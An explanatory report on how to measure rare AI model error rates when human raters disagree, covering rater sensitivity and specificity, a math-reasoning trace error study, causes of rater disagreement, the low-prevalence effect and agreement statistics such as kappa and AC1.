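# Measuring rare errors when human raters disagree and samples are small

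## What makes a rare error rate hard to measure with human raters?

The error rate of an AI model is the share of its outputs that are wrong under a stated definition, such as answers that contain a false statement or solutions that rest on a faulty step. Developers use error rates to compare models, and *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out that these comparisons inform decisions about release. A computer can check some outputs, for instance by comparing a number with an answer key. But there is no such key for many of the errors that matter to safety, so people have to read the outputs and decide which are wrong.

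Error rates are hard to measure well when errors are rare, as they often are in current systems. On the reliability test in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly at a high effort setting, with a margin of 1.5 points either way. That is compatible with error rates from 0.7% to 3.7%, a fivefold spread. Events that matter to safety can be rarer still. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warned that small differences in how it measures such events can change the reported figures significantly. The clinicians who judged the model's responses for OpenAI agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

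### Terms and a worked case

An *item* is one model output that people judge, such as an answer or a conversation. A *rater* is a person who labels an item as an error (flags it) or not an error (passes it). The *true error rate* is the share of all items that are errors under the stated definition (called the prevalence in medicine and the base rate elsewhere). The *measured rate* is the share of items that raters label as errors, before any correction.

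Two numbers describe how accurate a rater is. *Sensitivity* is the probability that the rater flags an item that is an error. *Specificity* is the probability that the rater passes an item that is not an error, and one minus the specificity is the *false positive rate*. The terms sensitivity and specificity come from medicine. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) defines them by comparing a test's results with those of a gold standard, a reference test that never errs. With AI outputs, the rater takes the place of the test, and the gold standard is whatever would settle whether the item is an error, though there may be no such standard.

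Suppose a rater with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 97% checks 200 items, of which 6 (3%) are truly errors. On average, the rater flags about 4 of the 6 errors and about 6 of the 194 sound items.

| | Item is an error | Item is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater flags it | 4 (true positives) | 6 (false positives) | 10 |
| Rater passes it | 2 (false negatives) | 188 (true negatives) | 190 |
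| Total | 6 | 194 | 200 |

The rater flags 10 of 200 items, which gives a measured error rate of 5.0% when the true rate is 3%. Before rounding, 4.2 of those flags are correct and 5.8 are wrong, so only 42% identify a real error. Where the example needs a second rater, that rater is equally accurate, and the two raters' mistakes are independent given an item's true status.

The measured rate is a sum of two parts:

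measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

In the worked case this is 0.70 × 0.03 + 0.03 × 0.97, or 2.1% from real errors and 2.9% from sound items. The arithmetic is the same whether a person or a machine does the labelling. Epidemiologists use it for diagnoses in patient files, as in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

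A rater who is right about 97% of sound items can still be wrong about most flags when sound items outnumber errors by 32 to 1, because the 3% of sound items flagged by mistake can outnumber the errors the rater catches. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Statistics Notes*, call the share of correct flags the positive predictive value and show how strongly it depends on prevalence. In a study where three quarters of the patients had a liver abnormality, 88% of a scan's positive results were correct. If only one quarter had one, 45% would be correct. Silveira, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, describe an HIV test with a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 98.5%. In a population where 0.24% of people carry the virus, only 13.7% of the test's positive results are correct.

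When errors are rare, the most familiar measure of a rater's quality, the share of all labels that are correct, is also misleading. The rater in the worked case scores 96% on it, but a rater who passes every item without reading it scores 97%. *Youden's index* (J), which William Youden proposed in 1950, avoids this problem. It equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so a perfect rater has a J of 1, and a rater who guesses or passes everything has a J of 0. The worked-case rater has a J of 0.67. Collot and colleagues show that the difference a rater reports between two models is, on average, the true difference multiplied by J. If the models' true error rates are 3% and 6%, this rater will on average report 5.0% and 7.0%, a gap of two points instead of three.

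The worked case assumes that a rater's sensitivity and specificity are fixed, which is a simplification even for laboratory tests. Habibzadeh cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, covering 416 studies, in which specificity was lower when the disease was more prevalent, while sensitivity barely changed. If raters behave similarly, a specificity estimated on a set with many errors will not exactly match their specificity on a set with few.

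### Too few errors to count, and wrong labels

Two separate problems are at work here, and it is easy to run them together because both make the reported number wrong.

*Sampling error* is the variation caused by which outputs happen to be sampled. Even with a perfect rater, the number of errors will vary between samples of 200 outputs from the same model. The expected number is 6, but about 94 of 100 such samples will contain between 2 and 10, giving a measured rate of 1% to 5%. Each error adds half a percentage point to the measured rate. Judging more outputs reduces sampling error.

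*Measurement error* comes from the labels, so rating more items does not reduce it. Suppose the imperfect rater from the worked case judges 20,000 items instead of 200. Of these, 600 (3%) are errors, and the rater flags 420 of them, along with 582 of the 19,400 sound items. The total is 1,002 flags, so the measured rate is still 5.0%. With this many items, the measured rate will nearly always fall between 4.7% and 5.3%, which makes the estimate precise but two points too high. The European Food Safety Authority makes the same distinction in its *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, explaining that a larger study reduces random error, while systematic error would remain even in an infinitely large one.

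A rater's false flags raise the measured rate and misses lower it, but when errors are rare the two can't be expected to cancel, because the rater has far more chances to flag a sound item than to miss an error. *The Effect of Random Error on Diagnostic Accuracy*, a study of how surveys measure malnutrition, reports that people who plan surveys commonly assume such mistakes cancel, and so put their effort into larger samples. In the worked case, the rater sees 194 sound items and only 6 errors, and false flags add about 6 items to the count while misses remove about 2. For the two to balance, the rater would have to flag only 0.9% of sound items, and even then they would balance only at a true rate of 3%. Fiedler states that the raw rate is unbiased only when the judge is perfect. This balance is strictly an exception, but it is a coincidence that a study can't be planned around.

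Wrong labels can determine results at the top of current rankings. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) examines the task of working out which meaning a word has in a sentence. The leading systems score within a point of one another, and a few percent of the reference labels are wrong. After independent experts corrected the labels of 211 items, GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost 5. Almost all of the model's apparent errors on those items were therefore errors in the labels. A larger test set with the same share of wrong labels would have had the same problem.

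### A published case: right answers with wrong reasoning

Both problems appear in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). The DeepMind researchers trained language models to solve grade-school math word problems from the GSM8K dataset and compared two kinds of feedback. Outcome-based feedback depends only on whether the final answer is right, while process-based feedback covers each step of the reasoning.

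The study measured two error rates, the first of which is much easier to trust. It is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. Every answer is a whole number, so a computer could check all 1,319 test problems against the key without a human rater. The best model had a rate of 12.7%, or about 168 wrong answers. The second is the *trace error rate*, the share of solutions with at least one incorrect reasoning step among those whose final answer is correct. Uesato and colleagues cared about this rate for safety reasons, because faulty reasoning behind a right answer tends to go unnoticed, whereas a wrong answer is easy to filter out.

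In one example, a man changes his face mask twice on every outing and goes out three times a day, and the problem is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model's solution includes the statement "there are 2 days in a day" but still reaches the correct answer, 12.

An answer key can't catch a step like that, so the group used human raters. Of 91 candidates, 21 qualified by labelling at least three of four test solutions correctly. The raters saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step that contained a major mistake, if any. They judged 200 solutions with correct final answers from each of 10 models, and each solution got two labels. In the terms above, each of these solutions is an item, and it counts as an error if any step is wrong.

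The study's main table gives the average of the two raters' rates for each model, with a range in brackets. The lower end of the range counts only the solutions that both raters flagged, and the upper end counts those that at least one rater flagged. Five of the ten models are enough to show the pattern. Some of them first learned by imitating human-written solutions, while others started from a prompt with five worked examples. A *reward model* is a second model that learns to score solutions, either from final answers or from human labels on the steps.

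| Training method | Name in the study | Average of raters (%) | Both flagged (%) | At least one flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with an outcome-trained reward model | SFT+ORM-RL | 3.4 | 0.0 | 6.8 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a process-trained reward model | SFT+PRM-RL | 3.8 | 0.5 | 7.1 |
| Prompt, then reinforcement learning with an outcome-trained reward model | Few-shot+ORM-RL | 5.5 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
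| Imitation only, answer chosen by majority vote | SFT | 11.4 | 4.8 | 18.0 |
| Prompt, then reinforcement learning on final answers; an outcome-trained reward model picks the solution | Few-shot+Final-Answer RL | 12.4 | 2.1 | 22.8 |

The average lies halfway between the two ends, apart from rounding, because a solution that only one rater flagged counts as half. The distance between the ends is the share of solutions on which the raters disagreed, about one in five in the last row. The first row is the study's headline result, a trace error rate of 3.4%. In that row the two raters never flagged the same solution, so the entire 3.4% comes from solutions on which they disagreed.

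These ranges describe only how two raters split on one set of solutions. They are not confidence intervals, which are computed so that, over repeated samples, they contain the true value a stated share of the time. The published ranges don't account for chance in which solutions entered the set. They may not contain the true rate even for those solutions, since both raters can miss the same error or flag the same correct solution. Uesato and colleagues printed five randomly chosen solutions that raters had marked as faulty, and said they would call one of them correct themselves. The rater had objected to a blank step before the final answer. Five solutions are far too few to estimate how often raters flag correct work, but this kind of mistake matters most when real errors are few.

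The study is useful here because it published this range. Readers could not tell from the averages alone how much of each figure depends on disputed labels. The group reported "significant noise in the trace error rates" but held that general trends were visible. A statistical test is needed to judge whether particular differences between the models are real.

The figures are out of date as a measure of what AI models can do. According to *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), the field regarded GSM8K as saturated by 2025 and attributed the remaining errors to bad labels, but the paper also found real failures among them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions from later open models and still found flawed reasoning behind correct answers across models and datasets,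 more often on harder problems. (They call such a solution a "false positive", a different use of the term from the one above.) *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines the reasoning in 237 solutions to physics questions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 99 questions it reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or physically impossible, so the answer key needed checking by a rater too.

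Counts calculated from the 2022 percentages are approximate, usually to within a solution or two. If each model had exactly 200 solutions, every percentage in the last two columns would be a multiple of 0.5, but many are not. For example, 6.8% of 200 is 13.6 solutions. Several rows fit a total of about 190 better; 5 and 16 solutions out of 190, for instance, give 2.6% and 8.4%. Some solutions probably dropped out before the group computed the rates. The 3.4% is about 7 solutions per rater, and the 11.4% is about 22.

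## Why do raters disagree, and why do they miss rare errors?

The raters in the study by Uesato and colleagues disagreed about one in five of one model's solutions, even though they had a reference solution. Such disagreement can come from carelessness, a badly written rule, solutions that are hard to judge, or raters who differ about what an error is. These causes look the same in a spreadsheet of labels, but they have very different implications for an error rate.

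### Four causes of disagreement

A *slip* is a mistake that the same rater would probably correct on a second reading. A rater who skims the face-mask problem may miss the words "there are 2 days in a day" and mark the solution correct. That label is noise because it reflects neither the quality of the solution nor the rater's opinion of it.

Unclear instructions make careful raters disagree. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) give the example of a policy that prohibits "offensive language" but leaves open whether a model may quote it for educational purposes. Suppose a chatbot quotes a slur while explaining its history. One rater applies the rule literally and flags the answer, while another assumes an exception for teaching and passes it, even though they may agree about whether the answer did any harm. Their disagreement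 also adds noise to the measurement of the model's behavior, and one more sentence in the guidelines would remove it. Hiring more raters would only show more precisely how many people read the rule each way.

Some items are borderline even when the rule is clear and the rater is paying attention. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a fact checker who labels the same article differently on two occasions, depending on which parts they focus on. Neither label is clearly a mistake, because the article is borderline and a yes-or-no label can't express that.

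Raters can also disagree because they judge the same content differently, even if nobody has slipped or misread anything. In an example from *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), a person tells a chatbot "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the person returns. Of 104 American raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racial violence explain the gap. A majority vote of the Black raters would count this item as an error, but a majority vote of the White raters would not. If a test set contained many such items, the model would have no single true error rate until someone decided whose judgement counts.

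However, one conversation is weak evidence about the two groups. When opinion is close to evenly split, groups this small will differ this much by chance in a few of every hundred conversations, and the dataset had 1,340. Better evidence comes from Homan and colleagues' statistical model of all the ratings, in which race, gender and age mattered mostly in combination.

The causes of disagreement call for different remedies. Oesterling and colleagues recommend training and quality control for raters who misunderstand the task or make mistakes, a clearer policy for ambiguity, and deliberation about whose views to include where values differ. A majority vote, the usual practice, treats all these causes alike. But the causes overlap. For example, a policy that a model should "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood" is vague, and anyone who makes it precise has to choose between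 rival ideas of equality. A definition doesn't always help, either. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which giving raters a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement. Asking raters to explain their decisions is slow, and it isn't very reliable because people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision.

### One correct label, or many

The traditional view is that each item has a correct label, so when raters disagree, at least one of them is wrong. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) traces the common practice of collecting several labels per item to this assumption, since agreement then serves as a check on quality. The view is clearly right about some errors. A day does not contain two days, even if raters think it does, so a trace error rate has a true value to estimate, apart from the question of which mistakes are "major". The view is also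 defensible when a developer pays raters to apply a written policy. A rater who sincerely objects to the policy and labels an item accordingly has still mislabelled it under the policy's definition.

The opposing view, often called *perspectivism*, treats the spread of labels as part of the result. If 40% of people find a reply harmful, a label of "safe" hides a disagreement that a developer would want to know about, especially if the 40% are the people the reply is about. Gordon and colleagues argue that, for contested tasks, the useful question is what share of the population would agree with a decision.

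Much of the dispute goes away once researchers specify which quantity they are measuring. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) distinguish trained raters, who apply detailed guidelines, from crowd raters, who report their own perception of harm. The "true severity" of an item means something different for each group, and they calculate their measures against either definition. The rate of policy violations and the share of people who object are both legitimate measures, but problems arise when researchers collect one and report it as the other. Statistics can't settle the remaining dispute over who should write the policy.

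### What 123 raters did with the same conversations

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on safety raters, using Google data collected to study disagreement. The smaller part of the dataset has 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The chatbot dates from 2022, so the data are useful for studying raters but of little use for assessing current models. Each of 123 raters in the United States judged all 350 conversations on 16 safety criteria, and a rater's "yes" on any criterion counted as an unsafe rating. The researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining 104 raters' ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

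A trust and safety expert also labelled every conversation, and five more experts checked the labels. The expert and the majority of the crowd disagreed on 34% of conversations. The expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30%, and the reverse happened in 4%. The share of unsafe conversations is 26 percentage points higher by the expert's labels than by the crowd's, a gap larger than most differences between models. The crowd may have overlooked violations or applied a more lenient standard, and Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to tell sincere disagreement from rater error.

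Counting a conversation as unsafe after a single "yes" probably adds some noise. If a rater had a 1% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each of 16 questions, independently, that rater would call 15% of safe conversations unsafe. But we shouldn't attribute all the disagreement to carelessness. The project was designed to preserve differences of opinion, yet in removing raters it had to decide which differences to discard. According to Homan and colleagues, raters could be marked for closer inspection if they disagreed with the others unusually often, but a rater who sincerely held a minority view might do the same.

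Later work also finds that raters agree little, but the evidence that demographics explain why is mixed. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) puts agreement on DICES at 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and found that demographic traits predicted the ratings only weakly. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, women gave higher harm scores than men on average. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which a rater's own habits or moral values predicted safety labels better than demographic group did, though its own analysis found that culture matters even in general safety datasets. Balancing a panel by age, race and gender is therefore sensible, but it may miss the differences that most affect ratings.

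Experts don't reliably agree either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), board-certified psychiatrists failed to reach a reliable consensus on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate. The paper attributes this to different clinical frameworks and norms. Such disagreement is a harder problem for measuring an error rate than disagreement among crowd workers, because no group is obviously better qualified to resolve it.

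### Asking the same person twice

Raters also disagree with themselves. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) collected 40 ratings for each of 990 conversations and repeated the exercise four months later. Nineteen raters took part both times, and their consistency varied widely. Eight contradicted their earlier answers fewer than ten times. The other 11 did so at least ten times, including one who did so 3,199 times. That is at least 13% of the answers that person repeated, even assuming they answered all 25 questions about every conversation in both rounds.

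About a quarter of the 990 conversations split the raters nearly evenly, with 15 to 25 votes on each side. Most studies use three to five raters per item, which would often be too few to reveal such a split. Three raters will all agree a quarter of the time on a conversation that divides people exactly in half.

Repeat ratings make it possible to estimate how much disagreement is noise. Gordon and colleagues define a rater's *primary label* as the one that the rater would give most often if asked many times, with no memory of earlier answers. Call the probability of giving the other label *p*. With two possible labels, a rater contradicts an earlier answer when exactly one of the two answers departs from the primary label, so the rate of self-contradiction *r* is

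r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Their main example is a set of online comments that raters had marked as toxic or not. Among comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, people who saw the same comment twice contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time. The formula turns this into a *p* of about 17.7%. If six of ten raters call such a comment toxic, the estimated share whose primary label is "toxic" is

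(observed share − p) / (1 − 2p) = (0.60 − 0.177) / (1 − 0.354) ≈ 0.65

Removing the noise moves the split from 60–40 to about 65–35, so most of the disagreement about this comment is stable. Most of the disagreement was also stable in ratings of adult content on web pages, where a classifier that always gave the majority's label would match 79.1% of the raw labels and 79.5% of the primary labels. For word sense disambiguation, a task with firmer answers, the figures were 98.7% and 99.7%.

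In the worked case, a second reading by the same rater could show whether the mistakes are random slips or come from fixed beliefs. If they are all random slips, about 14 of the 200 items will get a different label the second time (11 sound items and 2 or 3 errors). If they all come from fixed beliefs, no labels will change. The measured rate averages 5.0% either way, but averaging many readings by the same rater would reveal each item's true status only if the mistakes are random slips.

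Retesting raters can't show whether their consistent answers are correct. Someone who has misunderstood the instructions will probably misunderstand them again, and a rater who doesn't know that a step in a proof is invalid will pass it every time. *Errors in visual search* reports a similar pattern in people looking for objects in pictures. They missed clearly visible targets almost at random, but tended to miss the same hard-to-see targets repeatedly. In a retest, those repeated misses would look like settled opinion.

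The correction can also erase good labels. If one rater in ten flags an item and *p* is 10% or more, the estimated share of raters who consider it an error falls to zero. When errors are rare and hard to spot, the lone rater may be right. Gordon and colleagues tested their method on 577 comments that had three or more labels from the same person. It closed about 27% of the gap between the accuracy score and the score based on raters' usual answers.

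### Rare things are easier to miss

Comparing raters' judgments with each other's, or with their own earlier ones, can't reveal a bias that all the raters share. One such bias is the *prevalence effect*, in which people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for, such as errors, when those things are rare.

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the low prevalence effect in 2005 with a visual search task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Researchers have since found the effect with baggage scans, road hazards and medical images, and experts show it too. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal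 screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed far fewer cancers. The miss rate in normal work was 30%, according to a news report on the study, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The two settings also differed in that a false alarm in the clinic has consequences for a patient, but the result fits the laboratory findings.

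The usual explanation for missing rare targets is that people demand more evidence before they call something a target when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe a consistent finding that misses rise and false alarms usually fall, while the ability to tell targets from other things stays much the same. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute most of the misses to drifting attention, after comparing searches at 10% and 50% prevalence in 60 people. Telling raters to be more suspicious would address the higher threshold for evidence, but shorter sessions might do more for attention.

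### When a majority does worse than one rater

The closest evidence on labelling for AI comes from *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026). Raters decided whether a picture of a white blood cell showed a *blast*, a type of cell that can indicate cancer. Hospital specialists had supplied the correct answers.

Epping and colleagues first reanalysed an experiment in which university students knew before each block of pictures what share would be blasts. When the share was 10%, the average student missed 51.1% of them. The researchers then drew seven judgements per picture at random and took the majority vote, which missed more blasts than the average individual did. When a typical rater is more likely to miss a target than to catch it, extra votes tend to make a miss more likely. The harm at 51.1% is small (seven identical,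 independent raters would miss about 52%), but a team that paid for seven labels per picture would have caught no more blasts than with one. At less extreme prevalences, the majority did better than individuals.

The second part was a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. One picture in three was a test picture with a known answer, and users received feedback after answering it. The rest were unlabelled, and 20% of these were blasts in every condition. Epping and colleagues varied the share of blasts among the test pictures (20% or 50%) and the form of the answer (yes/no or a probability on a slider).

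When half the test pictures were blasts, users missed fewer blasts among the unlabelled pictures but raised more false alarms, even though the unlabelled pictures had not changed. This happened with both forms of answer. The users had evidently learned from the feedback how often to expect a blast.

The probabilities could then be *recalibrated*, which means using the test pictures to learn how far the stated probabilities are from the truth and then adjusting them. The adjustment multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another. The results with 20% blasts in the feedback were as follows.

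| Labels (20% blasts in the feedback) | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, yes/no or probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, probability recalibrated | about 60% | about 3% |
| Nine people, yes/no | 28% | under 3% |
| Nine people, each recalibrated | about 55% | under 3% |
| Nine people, each recalibrated, then the average recalibrated | about 9% | about 3% |

Recalibrating each person separately raised the miss rate. Recalibrating the group's average as well cut it to about 9%, because the group had ranked the pictures well but set its probabilities too low. In one example, about three quarters of the pictures that the group gave a probability between 29% and 43% were blasts. All the pictures in that range had counted as "not a blast" because their probabilities were below one half. Averaged probabilities preserved this information, and even without recalibration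 they gave a much lower miss rate than nine yes-or-no votes.

These remedies are meant to help raters catch rare events, and they do not necessarily make a measured rate more accurate. In the worked case, catching every error would add only 0.9 percentage points to the measured rate, while each extra percentage point of false positives would add almost a full point. Feedback on items that include many errors could therefore help raters find errors and still push the measured rate further from the truth. The results also may not fully carry over, because judging a cell takes a glance while checking a chain of reasoning takes minutes, and the lowest prevalence tested was 10%, well above the 3% in the worked case.

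### Sensitivity changes with the model

The direction of the bias isn't certain either. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* that people can widen a category when examples of it become rare. As blue dots became less common, participants began to call purple dots blue, and when unethical requests became rare, they began to object to innocuous ones. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrasted this effect, which lowers the threshold for counting something as an example, with the classic one, which raises it.

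Which of them appears seems to depend on feedback. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues review, people who learned after each item whether they were right became stricter about calling something a target when targets were rare. Without feedback, the shift often disappeared and sometimes reversed. The students who missed 51.1% of blasts got no feedback in the main session, but they had been told the prevalence, which may have had the same effect. Raters of AI outputs could be in either position, since some platforms give regular feedback on test items and others give none. Raters may also have heard that the model they are checking is very good, which could work like being told that errors are rare.

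A rater's sensitivity therefore depends partly on the work they are given, and it can fall as a model improves. Specificity can change too. Suppose a developer halves a model's true error rate from 6% to 3%. Raters as accurate as the one in the worked case report an error rate of 7.0% for the old model, but the rate they report for the new one depends on how they react to seeing fewer errors. The sizes of the shifts below are invented, but they are modest compared with those in the experiments.

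| Raters' reaction to the better model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured rate of new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 97% | 5.0% |
| They become stricter about what they flag | 50% | 98% | 3.4% |
| They widen their idea of an error | 80% | 95% | 7.3% |

A true improvement of three points can look like 3.6 points or like a slight deterioration, however many items the raters judge.

The simplest way to protect a comparison between two models is to shuffle their outputs into one stream and hide which model produced each. Raters then see a single prevalence of errors, and whatever threshold they adopt applies to both models. If half the items in a test set are errors, raters who know or sense this are likely to catch a larger share of them than they would in ordinary work. Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of known items: one for feedback, with as many errors as training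 requires, and another for measuring accuracy, with errors as rare as they are in the real stream.

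## What do agreement statistics show when errors are rare?

Many tasks have no items with known answers, so studies often report how well raters agree with each other, usually as a single number. When errors are rare, that number can be close to its maximum even if the raters hardly ever flag the same item.

### Five measures of agreement

Two raters who label the same items sort them into four groups. In the worked case, the 200 items divide like this on average.

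| | Second rater flags | Second rater passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater flags | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| First rater passes | 7 | 183 | 190 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Call the four counts *a* (both flag), *b* (only the first flags), *c* (only the second flags) and *d* (neither flags), with *n* items in all. *Percent agreement*, written p_o below, is the share of items that get the same label from both raters. Three of the other measures subtract the agreement that chance would produce, p_e, and rescale the result so that 1 is perfect:

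coefficient = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Chance-corrected agreement statistics differ in how they define chance agreement. *Cohen's kappa*, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, uses the agreement expected if the raters kept their own flagging rates (p₁ and p₂) but labelled independently. *Krippendorff's alpha* uses the average flagging rate *p* for both raters and adds a small correction for sample size. It also works with more than two raters and with missing labels. *Gwet's AC1* uses a much lower figure for chance agreement, which has long been disputed. *Positive agreement* leaves out the items that both raters passed. It is the share of one rater's flags that the other rater matched, averaged over the two raters if they flag at different rates.

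| Measure | Formula for two raters and yes/no labels | Worked case |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | p_o = (a + d) / n | 93% |
| Cohen's kappa | p_e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) | 0.27 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − [(2n − 1) / 2n] × (1 − p_o) / [2p(1 − p)] | 0.28 |
| Gwet's AC1 | p_e = 2p(1 − p) | 0.92 |
| Positive agreement | 2a / (2a + b + c) | 31% |

The 93% overstates how well the raters agree on errors, because 183 of the 186 agreements are items that neither rater flagged. Two people who each flagged 10 items at random would agree on 90.5%, and two people who passed everything would agree on 100%. Positive agreement is much lower. When one of the worked-case raters flags an item, the other passes it more than two-thirds of the time. That is still much better than random flagging, where only 5% of flags would match.

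None of the five measures accuracy, because raters can agree on the same mistake.

### Why kappa depends on the error rate

Kappa corrects for chance, but it still can't serve as a fixed grade for a team of raters. The reason is easiest to see for two raters who flag equally often. Write *m* for the measured rate and *q* for the share of items that both flag. Kappa then simplifies to

kappa = (q − m²) / [m(1 − m)]

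Now suppose the raters are equally accurate and their mistakes are independent given an item's true status. If *r* is the true error rate, *m* is the sum of correct and false flags given earlier, and *q* has the same form with each flagging probability squared:

q = r × sensitivity² + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)²

Subtracting m² from *q* leaves r(1 − r) times the square of the gap between the two flagging probabilities, the one for errors and the one for sound items. That gap is J, so

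kappa = r(1 − r)J² / [m(1 − m)]

The denominator is the variance of one rater's labels, and the numerator is the part of that variance that comes from real differences between errors and sound items. In the worked case, the ratio is 0.0131 / 0.0476, or 0.27, so about a quarter of the variation in the labels reflects the items' true status and the rest is noise. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives a version of this formula for raters whose sensitivity equals their specificity.

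With the raters' accuracy held fixed, the measures move in different directions as errors become more common.

| True error rate | Measured rate | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% | 94% | 0.13 | 0.93 | 16% |
| 3% | 5.0% | 93% | 0.27 | 0.92 | 31% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 91% | 0.46 | 0.89 | 51% |
| 30% | 23.1% | 83% | 0.53 | 0.74 | 64% |

Equally good raters may therefore have a kappa of 0.53 on one dataset and 0.27 on another. Verbal labels for kappa make this hard to see. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, the widely used scale by Landis and Koch calls 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", and its creators acknowledged the boundaries were arbitrary. On that scale, the same raters' agreement would drop from "moderate" to "fair" when they moved from a bad model to a good one.

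When errors are rare, kappa can also be higher for raters who miss errors than for raters who wrongly flag sound items. At a true error rate of 3%, a rater who catches every error but flags 3% of sound items has a kappa of 0.49 with a colleague who has the same error rates. A rater who misses 30% of errors but never flags a sound item has a kappa of 0.69 with a similar colleague. A team that chose raters by kappa would pick the second rater, who might be the right choice for estimating an error rate but would be a poor choice for finding dangerous outputs.

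### The kappa paradox and the dispute over AC1

Feinstein and Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa in 1990. The better known is that raters can agree on nearly everything and still get a low kappa, because one label dominates. The other is that, for the same percent agreement, kappa can be higher when the raters flag at different rates. If one rater in the worked case had made all the disputed flags, that rater would have flagged 17 items and the other 3, and kappa would have risen slightly, from 0.27 to 0.29.

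*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* illustrates the first paradox with two examiners who rated 60 eyes as "breeding yes" or "breeding no". They agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of those agreements were "yes" and one was "no". In the paper's altered version of the data, with 27 joint "yes" ratings and 26 joint "no" ratings, kappa rose to 0.77 while percent agreement stayed the same. The two versions differ in agreement on "no" ratings as well as in prevalence. In the original data, both examiners said "no" for 1 of the 8 eyes that at least one of them rated "no". In the altered data, they did so for 26 of 33, which gives anyone who cares about the "no" ratings good reason to trust the second pair more.

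Gwet considers the low kappas misleading. In one example from the 2008 paper, two raters decide whether 125 people have some trait. They both say yes for 118 people and disagree about the other 7, which is 94.4% agreement. Kappa is −0.02, while Gwet's AC1 is 0.94. Gwet objects that kappa's correction for chance assumes any label could match by luck, whereas real raters guess only when an item is hard.

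AC1 comes from a model of such guessing, in which a rater who is sure of an item labels it correctly and a rater who is unsure tosses a fair coin. When at least one rater guesses, the two agree half the time, and the model counts those agreements as due to chance. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the labels are split, using 4p(1 − p). Halving that gives the 2p(1 − p) in the formula for AC1. Gwet then simulated raters who guessed 5% of the time, with 95% of the items being of one kind. Kappa came out 32% to 39% below the true reliability as the model defines it, while AC1 was within 1% of it.

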